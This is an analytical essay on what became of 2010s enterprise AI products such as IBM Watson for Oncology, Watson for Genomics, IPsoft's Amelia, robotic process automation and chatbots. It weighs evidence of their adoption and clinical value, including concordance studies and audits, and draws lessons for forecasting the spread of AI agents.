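# What became of the enterprise cognitive agents and expert systems sold in the 2010s, and what they imply for forecasts of AI agents

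## The products, and the stages between a sale and lasting use

During the 2010s large organisations bought several kinds of software that sellers presented as machine labour. Sellers said it would take over much of the routine work of clerks and call-centre staff and, in some accounts, part of the judgement of doctors and financial advisers. The best-known products were IBM's Watson, IPsoft's Amelia, robotic process automation and customer-service chatbots. Companies are now buying AI agents on a similar promise, and enough time has passed for the earlier products to provide one of the few available tests of how such promises turn out. Claims of adoption need careful interpretation, because "the bank has adopted Amelia" can describe anything from a signed contract to a system that answers most of the bank's calls.

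### Four products sold as labour

IBM built Watson to play *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz in which a wrong answer costs money. For each clue, the program generated many possible answers, searched its stored texts for evidence on each, scored the evidence and combined the scores into a single confidence figure. It answered only when that figure passed a threshold. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues estimated in *Building Watson* (2010) that, to compete with the best human players, a system would have to answer about 70% of the questions, get more than 80% of those right, and take three seconds or less over each.

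Any product that answers questions needs something like this confidence threshold. Ferrucci and colleagues give the example of a program that would get 40% right if it had to answer every question. If its confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and it attempts only the half it scores highest, it gets 80% of its attempts right. If the scores carry no information, it gets 40% right however few it attempts. Raising the threshold leaves more questions for people and, if the scores are informative, lowers the share of answers that are wrong.

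After Watson beat the show's champions in 2011, IBM sold the technology under the name cognitive computing, a marketing term for software that reads text, answers questions and ranks options. John Kelly, the director of IBM Research, defined it in *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing* as systems that "learn at scale, reason with purpose, and naturally interact with humans". The promise to buyers, in the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Your cognitive future* (2015), was that such systems would capture the expertise of an organisation's top performers and spread it to everyone else. The same document also has a more modest description, in which the systems of the day acted as advisers that suggested options while people made the final decision. They needed a good deal of teaching, too. At USAA, an American financial company that serves military families, a team spent more than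 six months training Watson to answer questions from people leaving the armed forces. In this respect Watson resembled the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that give advice in a narrow field from rules or examples supplied by human specialists. David Ferrucci, the scientist who led the project, told IBM colleagues at the time that Watson was no all-purpose answer machine, according to Lohr (2021), in *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?*

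Amelia was a virtual agent, software that converses with customers or staff to answer questions or complete requests. It came from IPsoft, a New York company that automated IT support and preferred the term "cognitive agent". By the company's account, in destinationCRM's *IPsoft Introduces Amelia, Its New Artificial Intelligence Platform* (2014), Amelia read the same manuals as a new employee, mapped the steps in each process itself, and learned more by observing human colleagues. The launch text promised buyers they could automate knowledge work "across a broad range of functions". Chetan Dube, IPsoft's chief executive, later promised service through "automated digital labor, not by armies of people" (APMdigest, *IPsoft Introduces 1Desk*). By February 2020, the company was inviting businesses to "hire" digital employees from an online marketplace (IPsoft, 2020).

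Robotic process automation, or RPA, uses programs called "robots" that follow fixed rules to click, copy and type in existing software as a clerk would. They log in, fill in forms, move files and apply if/then decisions. Because they use the same screens as the clerk, the buyer does not have to rebuild the systems underneath. RPA involves no conversation and, in its basic form, no artificial intelligence. Deloitte's *The robots are ready. Are you?* (2017) defines RPA this way and lists artificial intelligence among the things it is not. Sellers' ambitions went far beyond these clerical tasks. UiPath's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2021), the prospectus with which the biggest RPA specialist went public, describes a journey to "the fully automated enterprise".

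Customer-service chatbots are also virtual agents, usually simpler than Amelia. A typical chatbot of the period compared a customer's message with a list of expected requests, then returned a prepared answer or started a simple transaction. It handed the conversation to a person when nothing matched. Buyers heard that most customer contact would soon need no staff. TTEC's *To Bot or Not to Bot*, a sales booklet from a customer-service contractor, opens with the claim that by 2020 a customer would manage 85% of the relationship with a company without dealing with a human.

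### How an AI agent differs

An AI agent of the 2020s is a system built on a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce language) that plans and carries out several steps with software tools. *ASTELD* (2026), a proposed classification of such systems, requires that an agent keep a memory between interactions, make multi-step plans towards the user's goal, use outside tools, and be able to act without a person approving each step.

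Chatbots, RPA robots and AI agents handle a refund request differently. A chatbot recognises the word "refund" and returns the refund policy. An RPA robot issues the refund if the expected fields of a form contain the expected values, but stops if someone has redesigned the form. An AI agent can read the customer's rambling email, look up the order, compare it with the policy, issue the refund and write the reply, without a developer having laid out those steps beforehand. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of the field, describes older rule-based agents as robust within the limits of their design but brittle outside them. The language model loosens those limits, which removes much of the work USAA had to do when it taught Watson one subject question by question. The agent still needs a login to the order system, and someone at the company must still be responsible for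 the refund.

*Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) notes that usage of "agent" has not converged and adopts a minimal definition that covers any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. A plain chatbot built on a language model meets this definition but not the stricter one in *ASTELD*, so two accurate counts of "companies using agents" could differ widely. The same product can also differ between buyers. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) points out that an agent's tools determine which actions it can take, while its autonomy depends on how the buyer configures it.

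### Six stages of adoption

Several steps lie between the sale of one of these products and its lasting use, and "adopted" can refer to any one of those steps.

| Stage | What has happened | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | The buyer or the vendor has made a deal or plan public | Whether anyone has switched the software on |
| Pilot | A limited group tries it, often with the vendor's staff at hand | Whether it works without that help |
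| Production | At least one team uses it for real work as a matter of routine | How much of the organisation's work it does |
| Scale | Many teams use it, for a large part of the work that suits it | Whether cost, speed or quality has improved |
| Measured effect | Someone has compared results with and without it | Whether the gain lasts |
| Survival | It is still in use years later, after its first sponsors have moved on | Whether a newer product will replace it |

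Evidence that a product reached one stage does not show that it reached the next. When IPsoft launched Amelia in September 2014, it had pilots at a number of large American companies, which put the product in the second row of the table but did not show that it had reached the third. The share of companies can fall sharply between stages. In Deloitte's 2017 survey, 53% of respondents had started with RPA, including companies still testing one to five robots, and 3% had more than 50 robots.

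The gap predates these products. In *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation*, Fichman and Kemerer (1999) gave the name "assimilation gap" to the difference between the number of firms that have acquired a technology and the number that have deployed it. They measured it for three software tools of earlier decades. The gap was moderate for relational databases, which became standard, and very wide for computer-aided software engineering, programs meant to automate much of a programmer's work. It tends to be wider when a technology becomes more valuable as others adopt it, and when the technology takes a lot of know-how to use. They warned against concluding from sales figures that a product is bound to become widely used.

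A good result also does not guarantee that a system stays in use. In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) traced commercial expert systems from the 1980s and found that most fell into disuse between 1987 and 1992, while about a third continued to thrive. Most of the short-lived systems fell out of use because users had not accepted them, developers had left, or the company's priorities had changed, rather than because of poor technical or economic performance.

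### Breadth and depth

Breadth is the share of organisations that use a technology at all. Depth is the share of their relevant work that the technology does. For example, an imaginary insurer might have 40 offices of equal size and use a virtual agent in one of them, where it handles 5% of requests. A measure of breadth counts the insurer as one adopter, the same as a rival whose software handles most of its requests. The insurer's depth is 1/40 × 5% = 0.125% of its requests.

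Breadth also depends on whether firms or employees are counted. Suppose the insurer has 4,000 employees, and nine neighbouring firms with 100 employees each have no such software. One firm in ten uses it, so breadth is 10%. But 4,000 of the 4,900 employees, or 82%, work at a firm that uses it. If the one office has 100 staff and all of them use the software, 2% of employees across the ten firms are users. All three figures are correct, and the depth inside the insurer is still about 0.1%.

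Real surveys vary in the same way. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, compared three American surveys from the end of 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, yet 78% of the labour force worked at firms that did. About 41% of workers used generative AI (software that produces text, images or code) in their jobs, and 12% had used it daily in the previous week. Much of the gap between 18% and 78% comes from firm size. Firms with 250 or more employees adopt AI most often, and they make up 0.9% of American firms but provide 56% of the jobs. Weighting by employment can therefore make use look heavier than it is. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which uses data on the business version of ChatGPT, found that larger firms were more likely to adopt it but used it less per employee once they had. Bonney and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI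 Diffusion*, come closer to measuring depth of use with Census Bureau data, in which 57% of the firms using AI had it in three business functions or fewer.

Diffusion, the spread of a technology over time, happens both across organisations and inside each one. Some scholars use the word more narrowly. In a review of the field, the information systems researcher Swanson reproduces a definition that keeps "diffusion" for the spread across organisations and calls the process inside each one "assimilation". Here diffusion covers both, so a forecast of it has to specify which one it covers.

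### What counts as evidence

Audits are the best source on what a product did in use, because auditors see contracts and invoices that the parties would rather keep private, and they gain nothing if the product succeeds. Lohr cites the $62 million that MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Texas, spent on a Watson project before shutting it down, a figure that comes from a public audit. But audits cover money and procedure and seldom test whether the software's advice was right, and private companies rarely publish them.

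Peer-reviewed studies come next, because others can check their methods. For medical software, the usual measure is concordance, the share of cases in which the system's recommendation matches that of human experts. High concordance does not show whether patients fared better, and a system with perfect concordance would only recommend what the experts already recommended.

Customers' own statements are weaker evidence, but those that contain numbers are often more revealing than they look. The Swedish bank SEB tried Amelia on its internal IT help desk. Computer Weekly's *Swedish bank uses Amelia the robot for customer services* reports its chief strategy officer's claim that in three weeks the software had held over 4,000 conversations with 700 users and resolved most of the queries on its own. IPsoft's *Amelia in Action* (2016) puts the number of staff served by the help desk at about 14,000,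 so about 5% of them had used Amelia in the first three weeks, which is a respectable start. An executive who sponsored a purchase also has some reason to speak well of it.

The word "resolved" can also mislead. The industry's standard measure for virtual agents is the containment rate, the share of conversations that the software finishes without passing them to a person. A customer who gives up and closes the window can count as contained. Gartner (2026), a research firm that advises corporate buyers, now warns service managers against turning chatbots into "containment traps". In a customer survey by Gartner (2019), only 9% reported resolving their issues completely through self-service of any kind, including chatbots.

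Company surveys cover firms that journalists never visit, but their results depend on who is asked and how. In November 2025 the US Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions". Measured adoption rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), and hardly any of the increase was new use. EIG (2026), an American research group, adds that some workers do not know that software they use at work contains AI. Surveyors can also have an interest in the results. Deloitte sells RPA projects, and its finding that productivity met or exceeded expectations for 86% of respondents rests on 32 answers, out of more than 400 in the survey.

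Company accounts are reliable about money, since the law punishes false ones, but contain little about use. UiPath reported 7,968 customers in January 2021, revenue of $607.6 million for the year and a net loss of $92.4 million. Revenue per customer was roughly $76,000, but that average could include a few very heavy users and thousands of light ones. The accounts also show that the total value of existing customers' contracts was 45% higher than a year earlier, which is decent evidence that many pilots grew. IBM claimed 40,000 Watson customers in 2021 but, as Lohr notes, published no separate financial results for the product, so investors could not check its growth in the same way.

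Vendors' case studies rank lowest as evidence. They can show that a named customer existed and what it was trying at a given date, but the vendor picks the customer, and nobody has to publish a follow-up when the contract lapses. IPsoft once said Amelia was "now being deployed" at more than 50 leading brands, a phrase that could describe either a pilot or full production.

The record is therefore lopsided. Auditors, reporters and writers of business-school cases study a cancer hospital that abandons a $62 million project, but not a robot that has copied invoice totals from one system to another every night since 2016. Vendors do publicise successes, but they choose which ones, so their publicity doesn't make the record representative. A forecaster needs a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called a reference class. Finding one requires a list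 of cases drawn up before the outcomes were known. Gill had such a list, a 1987 catalogue of commercial expert systems, and could telephone the owners to ask what had happened since. A success rate for the 2010s based only on the famous cases will probably be too low.

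## IBM's Watson in cancer care: the claims checked against hospital use

Accounts of Watson in medicine often merge two projects. The Oncology Expert Advisor was a custom system that MD Anderson commissioned from IBM for its own doctors, in the hope of extending it to other hospitals. It cost about $62 million, was the subject of an audit, and never went into routine use. Watson for Oncology was a commercial product that IBM developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and sold to hospitals on several continents. Best Practice AI's *MD Anderson Cancer Center project developing automated cancer treatment recommendation system* mentions the March 2012 deal that preceded its development. The leaked complaints about unsafe advice concern Watson for Oncology.

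### The Oncology Expert Advisor

In October 2013 MD Anderson (2013) announced that it was using Watson in its "mission to eradicate cancer". After a year of work with IBM, it had a prototype. The finished system was to read a patient's notes and test results, compare them with published research and treatment guidelines, and offer the doctor options with evidence for each, including clinical trials open to the patient. Doctors across the hospital's network would be able to consult it on a computer or mobile device. A month later, MD Anderson told patients in *The future of cancer treatment and research* (2013) that doctors would "soon" use the system, starting with leukaemia.

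MD Anderson's contract with IBM dated from June 2012, and the parties extended it 12 times, according to the trade magazine CIO. The project began with myelodysplastic syndrome, a disorder of the blood-forming cells that it classed as a leukaemia. It added five more types of leukaemia eight months later, and lung cancer two years after that. Rob Merkel of IBM said the project moved to lung cancer because it was in an "evaluation phase", according to *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold* in Becker's Hospital Review. IBM had a financial reason to get beyond evaluation. Dinsmore's *More Trainwreck Thoughts* quotes a contract clause that would have given the company about a third of the value the hospital derived from a working system, with a minimum of $450,000 a month.

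By the end of August 2016, MD Anderson had paid outside firms a little over $62 million. CIO reports that almost $40 million went to IBM and over $21 million to PwC, a consulting firm that worked on the business plan and on links to hospital databases. Other accounts put PwC's share at $23 million, which is roughly what remains of the total after IBM's share.

Auditors at the University of Texas System, which owns the hospital, reviewed these payments and how MD Anderson had chosen its contractors. Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* gives the audit's title, which begins *Special Review of Procurement Procedures*. Fierce Biotech reports that the hospital had awarded six of seven service agreements without competitive bidding, that its IT department had not approved the project, and that fees were consistently just below the amount that needed board approval.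 The hospital had also paid contractors whether or not they finished the work in the original contracts. William McRaven, the university's chancellor, replied that research goals naturally shift, and that the incomplete paperwork made it impossible to determine whether contractors had met the revised milestones.

*IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* reproduces the auditors' account of how far the Oncology Expert Advisor had got. As of September 2016, no clinic was using the system and no hospital outside MD Anderson had piloted it. IBM had ended its support on 1 September. The agreement then in force prohibited using the system to treat patients, except to test and evaluate it. Internal pilots for leukaemia and lung cancer had run on MD Anderson's old medical-records system, ClinicStation. In 2016 the hospital switched to Epic, and nobody adapted the Oncology Expert Advisor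 to read the new records system. Of the six stages of adoption, the project reached the pilot stage.

IBM answered that the auditors had assessed "procurement practices, not the value or functionality" of the system, and pointed to their mention of 90% accuracy in lung cancer decisions. Engadget's *Watson-based cancer project paused after running aground* (2017) prints the whole statement. A spokesperson also told Forbes that the hospital could probably have deployed the system had it chosen to. IBM was right about the scope of the audit. The auditors warned against reading their report as an opinion on the science, which an external consultant was reviewing separately. The 90% figure is harder to assess because IBM's statement gives neither the number of cases nor the standard of accuracy. The doctors who tried the prototype praised it, and one told the Washington Post in 2015 that its ability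 to put together a patient's history was "amazing". That is a good sign that it could read records well, but it leaves open whether its treatment advice was any better than the doctors' own.

Lynda Chin, who led the project, gave several explanations for its end. She told STAT, a medical news outlet, that doctors' abbreviations, errors and shorthand made records much harder for a machine to read than expected. The biggest obstacle, in her view, was a lack of data. Even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to show which subgroups respond to which treatments, and Watson had no network of hospitals to supply more. But according to Dinsmore, she told the auditors that partner hospitals lacked interest and that security reviews took too long. Dinsmore, a harsh critic, concludes that nobody wanted the product. The change of records system cannot be the whole explanation either, because the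 university's regents had approved the external phase in February 2014, about two years before the switch, and no outside pilot had followed.

### How Watson for Oncology produced its advice

The fullest public description of the commercial product is a September 2017 STAT article, republished in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. For each type of cancer, specialists from Memorial Sloan Kettering first met with IBM engineers and decided which facts about a patient mattered and which treatment they preferred for each combination of facts. STAT's reporters watched five engineers and three oncologists work on bladder cancer. The group discussed patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. Removing the bladder seldom cures such patients, and the evidence for the alternatives is thin, but the doctors still had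 to label each treatment green (recommended), orange (a possible alternative) or red (not recommended).

After these sessions, the team used practice cases to reinforce the doctors' choices in the software. In every case, they trained it to recommend what Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors would prescribe. The software did not learn from whether patients had lived or died.

A hospital that bought the product then had to supply its own patients' details. If the hospital linked Watson to its electronic records, the software could extract much of the text, which a clinician had to verify. Otherwise, someone typed the details in. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week entering data and then clicked a button labelled "Ask Watson". The software sorted the treatments for each patient into the three colours. It also searched published literature for studies to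 display beside its suggestions, but those studies did not affect the ranking.

IBM's publicity made this last step easy to misunderstand. *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine on the future role*, a journal article, reports that the system had taken in nearly 15 million pages of medical text by December 2015, but cautions that its recommendations came from the New York doctors' training. Jupiter's medical director for thoracic oncology called Watson "a worldwide consultation". Deborah DiSanzo, the head of IBM's Watson Health division, told STAT that the amount of data removed any bias, though IBM later said she had been speaking of Watson in general. Andrew Seidman, one of the New York hospital's lead trainers, called the training "a very unapologetic bias" and defended it by saying that few doctors anywhere had as much experience.

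Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, found that the evidence Watson displayed did not always support its advice. Watson sometimes suggested a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. Kang normally gave taxanes only when it had, and the study Watson displayed as support was of patients whose cancer had spread. Watson could not explain the recommendation because it had not derived the recommendation from the study.

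Watson for Oncology was close to an expert system, despite the talk of cognitive computing, and that made it slow to update. Adding a new paper to the library could change the studies it displayed, but changing a recommendation required doctors to revise their choices and engineers to load new cases. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, gave the example of a research presentation that, within a week, changed treatment guidelines worldwide for lung cancer that has spread to other organs. "It's been a struggle to update," he said. By then a couple of dozen doctors had needed nearly six years to cover seven cancers. IBM expected to reach 12 by the end of 2017 and claimed 13 in mid-2018. Each new cancer gave the same small group more material to keep current.

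### What the agreement studies measured

Most research on Watson for Oncology measured concordance, or how often its recommendations matched doctors' decisions, usually those of a tumour board, where specialists from several fields discuss difficult cases.

The best-known study comes from Manipal Hospitals in India and covered 638 breast cancer cases. According to IBM's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care*, Watson first analysed cases from two years earlier and agreed with the original decisions of the hospital's tumour board in 73% of them. The board then reviewed cases again in the light of current science, and agreement rose to 90%. IBM called the study double-blinded and took the rise as proof that Watson had kept up with research. The journal version reports 93% agreement. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites that figure along with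 other Indian results of 96.4% for lung cancer, 92.7% for rectal cancer and 81% for colon cancer.

The agreement rate rose in the re-review because the doctors changed their answers, while Watson's stayed the same. It was reasonable to ask what the doctors would now prescribe, since comparing current software with a two-year-old decision penalises the software for being up to date. But if a panel re-reviews only the cases where it disagreed with the software, the agreement rate can only rise or stay the same, because the panel never reconsiders the cases that already matched.

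Agreement also fell where advice would have been most useful, to 45% for metastatic breast cancer. IBM said Watson "wasn't wrong" in these cases and that doctors had overridden sound options because of a patient's particular circumstances. That may be true of many of the cases, but a concordance study can't settle it because it measures only how often Watson and the doctors agreed.

*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies covering 2,463 patients in India, China and South Korea. It is often cited for an overall concordance of 81.5%, which counts a match whenever the doctors chose a treatment that Watson either recommended or listed "for consideration". That figure covers only eight of the studies and 1,807 cases, because the ninth did not report the "for consideration" options separately. Counting only recommended treatments,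 agreement across all nine studies was 52.7%.

Seven of the studies, with 1,738 cases, had complete data on where the doctors' choice fell in Watson's ranking:

| Watson's rating of the treatment the doctors chose | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended (green) | 959 | 55.2% |
| For consideration (orange) | 503 | 28.9% |
| Not recommended (red) | 166 | 9.6% |
| Not among Watson's options | 110 | 6.3% |

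In about one case in ten, the doctors chose a treatment that Watson advised against. Agreement varied by disease. In the pooled data, with green and orange both counted, it was about 89% for breast cancer and 58% for gastric cancer. Manipal's 638 breast cancer cases and 362 cases of other cancers make up 55% of the 1,807 cases behind the headline figure. None of the studies was a randomised trial.

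Averages of published studies can also miss unfavourable results. At Rigshospitalet, a large hospital in Copenhagen, doctors agreed with Watson in only about 33% of cases, and the hospital decided not to buy it. Leif Jensen, who directs the centre that includes its oncology department, thought the system gave too much weight to American research. The study had not been published when STAT reported on it. STAT also found that customers or IBM staff had taken part in every study but one. A hospital that has already bought the software, or has trained its doctors in the American style, is more likely to produce a high figure than one testing it sceptically.

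Some disagreements with Watson came from insurance coverage and cost rather than medical skill. Korean researchers found that the national insurance system did not cover the treatment Watson suggested most often for breast cancer. In one Chinese review, the main reason for disagreement was what patients could afford.

### Why agreement is not benefit

Suppose Watson agrees with a hospital's doctors about 90 of 100 patients. Those 90 get the treatment they would have had anyway, so treatment can improve only for those of the other ten whose doctors change their minds. If the doctors change four decisions, three for the better and one for the worse, the net gain is two patients in 100. If all four changes are for the worse, the concordance rate is still 90%. To tell these situations apart, researchers have to follow patients, ideally by randomly assigning hospitals or patients to treatment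 with or without the software and comparing the results.

By September 2017 IBM had completed no such study, though its executives told STAT that they were pursuing research on the effects on doctors and patients. Andrew Norden, who had until recently been Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, rejected the idea that IBM should have run a clinical trial before selling, saying that nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes. The comparison fails because a parachute has an obvious effect on the person wearing it, while advice that matches the doctor's own decision does not change the treatment.

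A better argument for concordance is that if Watson agrees with a tumour board nearly all the time, it might stand in for the board on cases the board has no time to discuss. S.P. Somashekhar of Manipal told STAT that there were five such cases for every one his board discussed. Those patients would otherwise have only one doctor's opinion, so the potential benefit is real, and it would be quick to deliver. Testing it would mean measuring how often a single doctor departs from what the board would have said, and whether Watson brings the doctor closer. Researchers did something similar with OncoDoc2, another cancer advice system. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, a review, lists agreement between the system and breast cancer meetings at 72.9% without the software and 93.4% with it. Such a comparison can at least show whether doctors act differently.

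At the hospitals STAT visited or contacted, Watson's usefulness depended largely on what the doctors already knew. At Jupiter, Watson suggested a chemotherapy regimen for a 73-year-old with lung cancer that the oncologists had already picked out. "It's fine," said Sujal Shah, one of the oncologists, who added that the accompanying articles made him more confident. He told Gizmodo that Watson sometimes served as an extra opinion when colleagues disagreed. Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok removed one reason for disagreeing with Watson by adapting it to local practice, including Japanese guidelines for gastric cancer, but its doctors then saw little point in having the software repeat what they had just taught it.

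UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia was at the other extreme. It had no cancer specialists, and its general doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Nan Chen, who managed the Watson programme at Bumrungrad, said patients there were getting top-level expertise they would otherwise have lacked. The claim is plausible, and UB Songdo is the strongest case for the product in the record. However, Chen's company owned most of the hospital, and nobody had published results for its patients. The near-perfect agreement there is also not comparable to the 93% at Manipal, because the Mongolian doctors were following the software, while Manipal's specialists had reached their own decisions first.

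Other users reported benefits that concordance does not measure. At Gachon University Gil Medical Center in South Korea, patients received a printed set of treatment options and articles, and junior doctors could point to survival rates on a screen when they disagreed with a senior colleague. In Taiwan, a hospital manager valued the time saved in searching the literature. These gains are modest, which makes them more believable, but none required Watson to be better at oncology than the staff.

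### The "unsafe and incorrect" advice

In July 2018 STAT published extracts from slides that Norden had presented inside IBM in June and July 2017, a few weeks before he left the company. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) summarises them. The slides included complaints from customers and criticism of the training. According to the slides, some of the advice conflicted with national treatment guidelines, and the team had trained Watson on a small number of cases chosen "without statistical input". Engineers had made up the patients in these cases, and one or two doctors had supplied the recommendations.

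In one example, a 65-year-old man had lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Watson suggested chemotherapy with bevacizumab, which carries a warning against use in patients who are bleeding seriously. Another slide quoted a doctor at Jupiter who said the hospital had bought the product "for marketing" and could not use it for most cases. According to the slides, IBM had also designed studies to produce favourable results, which is another reason for caution about the concordance figures.

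Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the unsafe recommendations came from tests of the system, and that no real patient had received them. It also defended the invented cases, saying that old records teach old treatments because standards of care change quickly, and that invented cases let doctors include options their hospital had seldom used. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it does not answer the objection that there were too few cases, from too few doctors. IBM said it had issued 11 software releases in the past year, adding national guidelines for several cancers. This suggests that the company had accepted at least part of the criticism, since the guidelines reduced the system's reliance on one hospital. Some outsiders thought the coverage unfair. Selanikio, in *The Shaming of Watson*, argued that the tool was solving problems and improving every year.

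The slides were an internal list of problems, so they cannot show how often Watson gave bad advice. The explanation about testing applies to the case of the bleeding patient, but not to the customers who had found the product of little use.

STAT found no deaths resulting from the software, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*. Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, writes that no patients were harmed. The lack of reported harm is what one would expect if specialists checked the advice and ignored the bad parts, but it is weaker evidence of safety at hospitals like UB Songdo. Memorial Sloan Kettering said the tool supplements a doctor's judgement. That protects patients best at hospitals where doctors know enough to overrule Watson, which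 are also the hospitals with the least to learn from it.

### Use per hospital, and withdrawal

In its reply to the 2018 story, IBM made its most specific claim about use, saying that its oncology and genomics products were used at 230 hospitals and had "supported care for more than 84,000 patients". That is an average of about 365 patients per hospital over the whole time each had been a customer. IBM added that the number of patients had almost doubled since the end of 2017. If so, about 40,000 were added in the first seven months of 2018, or around six a week at each hospital.

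Both figures are rough. The 84,000 includes patients for whom doctors used only the genomics software, which analyses tumour genes, so fewer than 84,000 had advice from Watson for Oncology. Some of the 230 hospitals may also have bought only the genomics software, and a few heavy users could account for most of the patients. IBM did not define "supported care", which could cover both a recommendation that changed a treatment and one that a doctor glanced at and closed. For comparison, MD Anderson in Houston alone was caring for more than 100,000 patients a year in 2013.

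The number of hospitals had grown. IBM's article on the Manipal study gave a figure of more than 30, and STAT counted more than 50 with agreements in September 2017, although only two were in the United States. The later figure of 230 is not directly comparable because it also includes the genomics customers. Still, adoption went beyond a handful of showcase pilots, and some hospitals routinely used the product with real patients.

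Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought. Even if all 84,000 patients had generated a fee, the total would have been only $17 million to $84 million over the whole period, excluding consulting charges. MD Anderson alone had paid IBM almost $40 million for a system it never put into use.

Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM stops development, sales of Watson for Drug Discovery* reports that IBM stopped developing and selling that related product because of poor financial performance. IBM continued to serve the companies that already used it. It later withdrew Watson for Oncology, less than a decade after the product went on sale. Hospitals could not keep using the last version because the software ran on IBM's cloud, and its recommendations would have gone out of date once the doctors in New York stopped revising them.

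## IBM's Watson as a business: targets, customer counts and the sale

In October 2013 Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, told colleagues she hoped Watson would bring in $10 billion a year within ten years. The Wall Street Journal obtained a transcript and reported her remarks in January 2014, according to IT Business Edge's *Is IBM Watson Struggling?* (2014). *IBM Carves Out Watson Business Headquartered In The Big Apple* (Morgan, 2014) cites the same transcript for a nearer goal of $1 billion by 2018 and total Watson sales so far of under $100 million. An IBM spokesman replied that the company was "making excellent progress", according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM struggling to monetize Watson* (2014). The same week, IBM gave Watson its own division, the Watson Group, and $1 billion to spend over the next few years, at least ten times Watson's total sales so far.

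### What IBM's accounts can show about the target

IBM did not publish separate results for Watson, so nobody outside the company can check the targets directly. In February 2016 Rometty defended this by saying that Watson was a young business she wanted to protect, and that some competitors had gone a decade without disclosing such figures. "We will disclose eventually," she told Fortune (2016), but five years later IBM still had not done so.

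A published figure for Watson revenue would also have needed a definition of Watson. According to MIT Technology Review's *Don’t Blame Watson for IBM’s Slide* (2016), IBM had put so many technologies under the Watson name that it was hard to tell what Watson was. IBM could therefore have raised the figure by renaming a product it already sold.

IBM's overall accounts are enough to rule out steady growth to Watson's $10 billion goal. Growing from $100 million in 2013 to $10 billion in 2023 means a hundredfold rise, or 58% a year for ten years, which is consistent with the goal of $1 billion in 2018. The real starting point was lower, since the $100 million covered all sales to date. On this path Watson would have had revenue of about $4.0 billion in 2021 and $6.3 billion in 2022, a rise of $2.3 billion. According to IBM's 2022 annual report, revenue grew that year by $0.8 billion in the group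 of software businesses that included AI and by just under $1.3 billion in consulting. Even if Watson had produced all the growth in both, it would have fallen short.

IBM reported growth in all four businesses within that software group, so a decline in one was not hiding a Watson boom in another. Data & AI, which probably included most Watson software, grew by only 1.5% after being flat the year before. IBM therefore almost certainly missed the $10 billion target, unless one counts older products sold under the new name. The $1 billion target is harder to judge because the reports don't specify whether it meant sales in a single year or in total, and because IBM bought companies in the meantime.

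### Watson for Genomics

David Ferrucci warned colleagues about Watson's limits, saying that a system built for a quiz show might fail a reading test for seven-year-olds. "It wasn't the marketing message," he told Lohr. Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, recalled suggesting narrow medical uses, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug, instead of cancer treatment. Both men were speaking years later, when it was clear they had been right. Watson for Genomics partly tests Kohn's advice, because its job was much narrower than recommending treatment.

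After a hospital sequences a tumour's DNA, a panel of specialists decides which mutations are "actionable", meaning that an approved drug or one in a clinical trial targets them. The work is tedious and easy to get wrong because the relevant research changes every week. IBM and the University of North Carolina were slow to settle on this use for Watson. Norman Sharpless, who headed the university's cancer centre, told Lohr that the two sides "talked past each other for about a year".

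In *Enhancing Next-Generation Sequencing-Guided Cancer Care Through Cognitive Computing*, Patel, Michelini and colleagues ran the software on 1,018 patients whom the university's panel had already assessed. It took about three minutes per patient. It found every actionable mutation the panel had found, and additional ones in 323 patients (32%). IBM wrote on its blog that a third of the patients "potentially had more options".

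By the time of the analysis, 98 of those 323 patients had died, 145 had no sign of disease, and 33 had withdrawn or lost touch with the hospital. The panel judged the findings valuable for the remaining 47, or 4.6% of the original 1,018. As far as the researchers knew, none of the 47 entered a trial as a result. The retrospective design put the software at a disadvantage, because some of the patients who had died might have benefited from an earlier answer. But for nearly a quarter of the 323, the new option was a trial that had opened within the previous month, so an earlier analysis would have missed it.

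All the extra findings came from seven genes that were not on the university's list of actionable genes. Once the university added them, its panel could look for mutations in them without Watson. The hospital needed someone to keep the list up to date, which is a useful service but a small one beside a $10 billion target.

A Japanese test also went fairly well. Itahashi, Kondo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Clinical Genome Sequence Analysis by Watson for Genomics*, compared the software with specialists at the National Cancer Center Hospital in Tokyo on 785 mutations. The software and the specialists agreed on whether a mutation was harmful in 89.8% of cases, and in 94.5% when the researchers retested the same mutations with a newer version. The second figure may overstate the software's performance, because IBM staff and the hospital's researchers had gone through the 80 disagreements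 together before the retest. The first version had failed to flag a well-known lung cancer mutation.

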